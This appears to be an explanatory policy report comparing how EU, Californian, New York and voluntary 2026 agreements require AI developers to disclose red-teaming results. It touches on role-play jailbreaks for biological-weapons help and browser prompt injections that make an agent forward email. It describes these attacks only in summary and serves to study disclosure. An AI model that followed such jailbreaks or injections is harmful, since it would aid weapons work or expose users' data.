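None of the main AI laws and agreements in Europe and the United States requires a developer to publish attack success rates by category. The European rules come closest, but the detailed results go to a regulator. US state laws require public summaries, and the two agreements that companies signed in autumn 2026 let the companies decide how much detail to give.

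| | Legal force | Results covered | Who receives them | What the developer may withhold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Binding | Documented attack tests for systemic risks | EU AI Office, on request | Everything, from the public |
| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary way to comply with the Act | All evaluation results relevant to systemic risks | AI Office in full; the public in summary | From the AI Office, only what national security law requires |
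| California's SB 53 | Binding | Summary of catastrophic-risk assessments | The public | Trade secrets and details that would endanger security or public safety |
| New York's RAISE Act | Binding from 1 January 2027 | Much the same as California | The public | Much the same as California |
| White House accord | Voluntary | Whether safety controls work | A committee of the company's board | No rule on publication |
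| Paris Call | Voluntary | "Non-sensitive findings" | The public | Anything sensitive, with no definition |

### The European rules

The AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning models whose failures could cause large-scale harm across the EU. The Act presumes systemic risk in any model trained with more than 10^25 operations. Under *Article 55*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, developers must evaluate these models with standardised, up-to-date methods and conduct and document adversarial testing. The law firm CMS, in *Legal Issues on Red Teaming in Artificial Intelligence*, quotes a further duty to describe the measures for that testing in detail. These documents go to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises such models.

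The duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and enforcement starts on 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The Code is optional, and a developer can show in other ways that it complies with the Act. Meta declined to sign it, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, has suggested that this chapter could shape what other countries expect of developers.

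The chapter, published by the European Commission (2025), requires a Model Report for each model. The developer must include all evaluation results relevant to systemic risks, explain how it ran and scored the tests, and compare scores across model versions and test settings. It must also estimate each systemic risk with safeguards in place and compare this with what the model can do when testers elicit its full abilities. The developer must normally give the AI Office the report by the day of release, but the office can allow a delay of up to 15 business days if it gets an interim report first.

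This amounts to a breakdown by hazard, but only for severe hazards. The Code names four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; offensive hacking; and harmful manipulation. Developers must also look for others, but ordinary fraud or leaked emails would rarely qualify as systemic risks. The Code doesn't require a breakdown by attack method. A developer that has already calculated a rate for role-play attacks would have to provide it if relevant, but a developer that calculated only an average would have only the average to provide.

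The AI Office gets at least five randomly chosen samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Officials can use them to check whether the requests were harmful and whether the judge scored the responses fairly, which readers of a system card usually can't do. But if 3% of attacks succeeded, five samples would have only a 14% chance of including a success (1 − 0.97^5). In a test with 88 combinations of hazard and method, they would cover at most five. The office can ask for more samples, and the developer must volunteer any individual run that matters to understanding a risk.

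The public gets much less information. If publication is needed to assess or reduce systemic risks, the developer publishes a high-level summary of the results. The developer can leave out commercially sensitive material and anything that would weaken its safeguards.

The Code also protects some outside testers. A developer can't normally delay publication of their findings for more than 30 business days, train its models on their test prompts without permission, or retaliate against them for publishing. It can insist on a longer delay in exceptional cases, such as when publishing the findings would materially increase a systemic risk. In return, testers must follow the developer's disclosure procedure and avoid creating significant risks to public safety. These terms are much more generous to testers than the non-disclosure agreements in some bug bounties, although a researcher who has signed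 such an agreement may not be covered.

### California and New York

California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026, requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a report when they release a frontier model. The report must summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results and the role of any outside evaluators. A frontier model is one trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU threshold, so a model between the two thresholds would have to meet the EU's extra duties but not California's.

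A developer could meet the requirement for a "summary" by publishing a rate for every attack method or by writing a paragraph concluding that the risk is low. If it removes information to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, it must keep the full version for five years. It must also describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, which lets readers at least learn that a result exists.

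The law also requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, but a successful jailbreak in a test isn't one by itself. A catastrophic risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, so a prompt injection that makes a browser agent forward someone's email would fall far below that threshold.

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. The version legislators first passed would have required developers to record specific tests and results in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them. The amended act follows California's approach more closely but sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting safety incidents, compared with 15 days in California.

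A company may be able to meet both European and Californian rules with one internal process. The non-profit evaluator METR drew on both sets of rules for a sample company policy, *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025).

### One result, several readers

Suppose a large developer signs the Code and makes 2,000 attempts to jailbreak a new model for help with biological weapons. With the filters off, 60 succeed (3%), and 45 of those use role-play. With the filters on, four succeed (0.2%). The same test would then produce several different documents:

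| Reader | What the developer must provide |
|---|---|
| EU AI Office | Both rates, how the test worked, at least five random samples, and the role-play figure if the developer has calculated it and it is relevant |
| The European public | At most a high-level description, such as "filters stopped nearly all attacks" |
| The Californian public | A summary of the results, with reasons for anything removed |

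This separation addresses much of the concern about helping attackers, because the AI Office can examine the role-play weakness while criminals can read only the summary. It resembles the controlled access that independent evaluators use, except that access is set by law rather than by the evaluator. But it helps buyers no more than controlled access does, and the AI Office would need enough technical staff to notice if a summary was misleading.

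### The White House accord and the Paris Call

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers: internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an outside auditor, and an independent committee of the board. The two-page accord creates no new regulatory requirements, though Trump called it morally binding.

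Under the accord quoted in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026), an auditor assesses whether a company's controls are "operating as intended". The result depends on what the company intended. If a filter is meant to block only requests about biological weapons and does so reliably, it could pass the audit even if the model helps with fraud every time. The auditor's report goes to the board committee, and the accord sets no format for attack results.

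Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026) reports that in December, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX (which now includes xAI) each agreed to hire an auditor by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. They set no date for the auditors to finish. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that the government also has agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, which give it a way to get its own results.

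Signatories of the Paris Call of 9 November agreed to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standardised format and to create a public repository, which could include red-teaming protocols and stress-test results. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine governments and nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft but not Google, Meta or xAI. Developers also promised to disclose known risks and to support independent evaluation where "appropriate and proportionate to the risk".

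A standardised public format would be a real change if the signatories adopt it. Its weakness is the word "non-sensitive", which a company could use to justify withholding almost any bad figure. Independent evaluators already disagree about whether a named model's weapons results are sensitive. The French group CeSIA complained that the call lacks enforcement power, as Stanciuc reports in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026).

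### Reporting standards

The Paris Call's format doesn't exist yet, but researchers and standards bodies have been working on several candidates. ISO/IEC 42119-8, part of an international series on AI testing, covers systems that take text prompts and produce text. That scope excludes attacks hidden in images or screenshots and fits chat better than agents, whatever breakdown the final version requires.

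Researchers proposed STREAM in 2025 as a standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations in system cards. Developers would report each test separately and explain which threat it relates to, how they scored it, which version of the model they tested, how uncertain the result is, and how well people do on the same task. This would prevent many misreadings of bare percentages. But STREAM is designed for tests of what a model can do, so a developer could follow it fully without reporting a success rate for any jailbreak.

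The broadest proposal is Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*. They object to publishing a score as just a model, a benchmark name and a number, because this removes the detail that a reader needs to judge the claim. Their format traces each score through up to five levels:

family → composite → benchmark → split → metric

A split is a subcategory of a benchmark, such as one hazard. The MLCommons rate for privacy under attack, 20.60%, would be listed under the AILuminate family, the jailbreak benchmark and the privacy split, with the share of unsafe responses as its metric. A reader could start from the overall rate and trace it down to the hazards. Showing attack methods as well would be more awkward because the format has only one level for splits, and a full table of hazards and methods would need 88 splits.

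Reuel and colleagues applied the format to about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models. For 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and measure, at least one basic setting needed to reproduce the score was missing. For 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark, only one party reported a score. When several organisations reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the project's 5% threshold about half the time.

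Most of these benchmarks don't measure jailbreaks, so the figures describe AI testing in general. The missing information could matter even more for attack results. The main settings the project checks for include output randomness and maximum response length, but not the attempt budget or the filters. A card could therefore pass the check without specifying whether the attacker had one try or 200.

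### The penalty for candour

In theory, developers would publish their attack success rates even if no law required it. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed in 1981 that buyers can infer poor quality from a seller's silence. Suppose five developers have attack success rates of 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 40%, and buyers assume that any developer who stays silent has the average rate, 15.2%. The best three would gain by publishing. Buyers would then expect an average of 30% from the other two, so the fourth would publish too, and everybody would know that the last one was the worst.

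That hasn't happened with AI models because buyers don't treat missing figures this way. Most don't know that a card could include a browser rate, so they don't notice when one doesn't. They also can't compare the figures that are published. Anthropic's 31.5% for browser attacks became a headline, while rivals that published no browser figure gave journalists nothing to quote. A product manager who saw this would have good reason to omit the next bad figure.

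A bad result can also have legal consequences. A signatory of the EU Code that finds an unacceptable systemic risk must restrict or withhold the model, or strengthen its safeguards and assess it again. A developer that tests less rigorously is less likely to find such a risk. The Code partly guards against this by requiring safety margins that account for weak testing and by making developers justify any decision not to use outside evaluators.

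Keeping quiet doesn't always protect a developer, though. The Fable 5 suspension began with reports from other companies, so Anthropic could not have avoided it by publishing less. Developers might test harder if regulators were more lenient about weaknesses that developers report themselves. Under a system that American aviation has had since 1976, pilots who promptly report their own unintentional violations can usually avoid a penalty. Regulators could give a developer similar protection for a limited time while it repairs the model, as long as it hadn't hidden the problem or ignored earlier warnings.

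### Would a common duty remove the penalty?

If every developer had to publish a browser rate, Anthropic's 31.5% would appear beside its rivals' figures. The developer with the worst result would still get bad headlines, but for having the weakest product rather than for being the only one to publish. Honest developers would not be at a disadvantage, because their rivals could not withhold results.

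This works only if the developers also use the same test. Anthropic's coding figure for Opus 4.8 got much worse from one card to the next, probably because of a stronger attacker. If the company had been required to publish a coding rate but could choose the attacker, it would have looked better by keeping the weaker one. Developers would then be penalised for thorough testing instead of for candour, which is worse because even they would know less about their own models. An outside evaluator that used the same attacks on every model would avoid this, as would a requirement to publish results from a shared test alongside the developer's own.

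Present laws are poorly suited to the problem because they concentrate on catastrophic or systemic risks. The figure that caused the trouble was for prompt injection in a browser, which matters to almost every company that buys an agent. A confidential report to a regulator may be enough for weapons, but only a duty to publish would get injection figures to the customers who need them.

### Ageing categories and box-ticking

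A reporting requirement for all developers would need a list of attack categories, and critics can reasonably object that any list would soon be out of date. A law written in 2023 might have required attack success rates for role-play and encoded text in a chat window. Developers would still be reporting those rates, although some of the worst recent results come from coding agents, which hardly anyone used in 2023.

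The EU avoids this by leaving attack categories out of the law. The Act refers to the state of the art, and signatories of the Code must update their Model Reports when test methods improve materially. They must also update reports on their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions. As a result, two developers can both comply while reporting results that nobody can compare. Legislators could instead require developers to report facts that don't go out of date, such as the number of test cases, the attempt budget, which filters were on and how often the judge is wrong. A standards body could then revise the categories every year, with some overlap between editions.

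Box-ticking is harder to prevent. Reuel and colleagues note that reporting checklists take a lot of effort, duplicate work and have rarely caught on. Their own format therefore lets evaluators leave fields empty, and software fills in what it can from published sources. But where a developer and an outsider had reported the same result, the outsiders had filled in 16.6% of the settings needed to reproduce it and the developers none. This is fairly strong evidence that a voluntary format alone won't get developers to disclose even harmless information, such as a temperature setting.

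Regulators can make it harder for developers to comply mechanically by asking for things the developers can't choose in advance, as the EU does with its random samples, or by testing a few unannounced categories. Both would add to the cost, which is one reason the Code lets small companies give less detail and California exempts companies with lower revenue from its risk summaries. The exemptions spare start-ups a burden they might not survive, but a small company can also release an open-weight model that nobody can withdraw afterwards.
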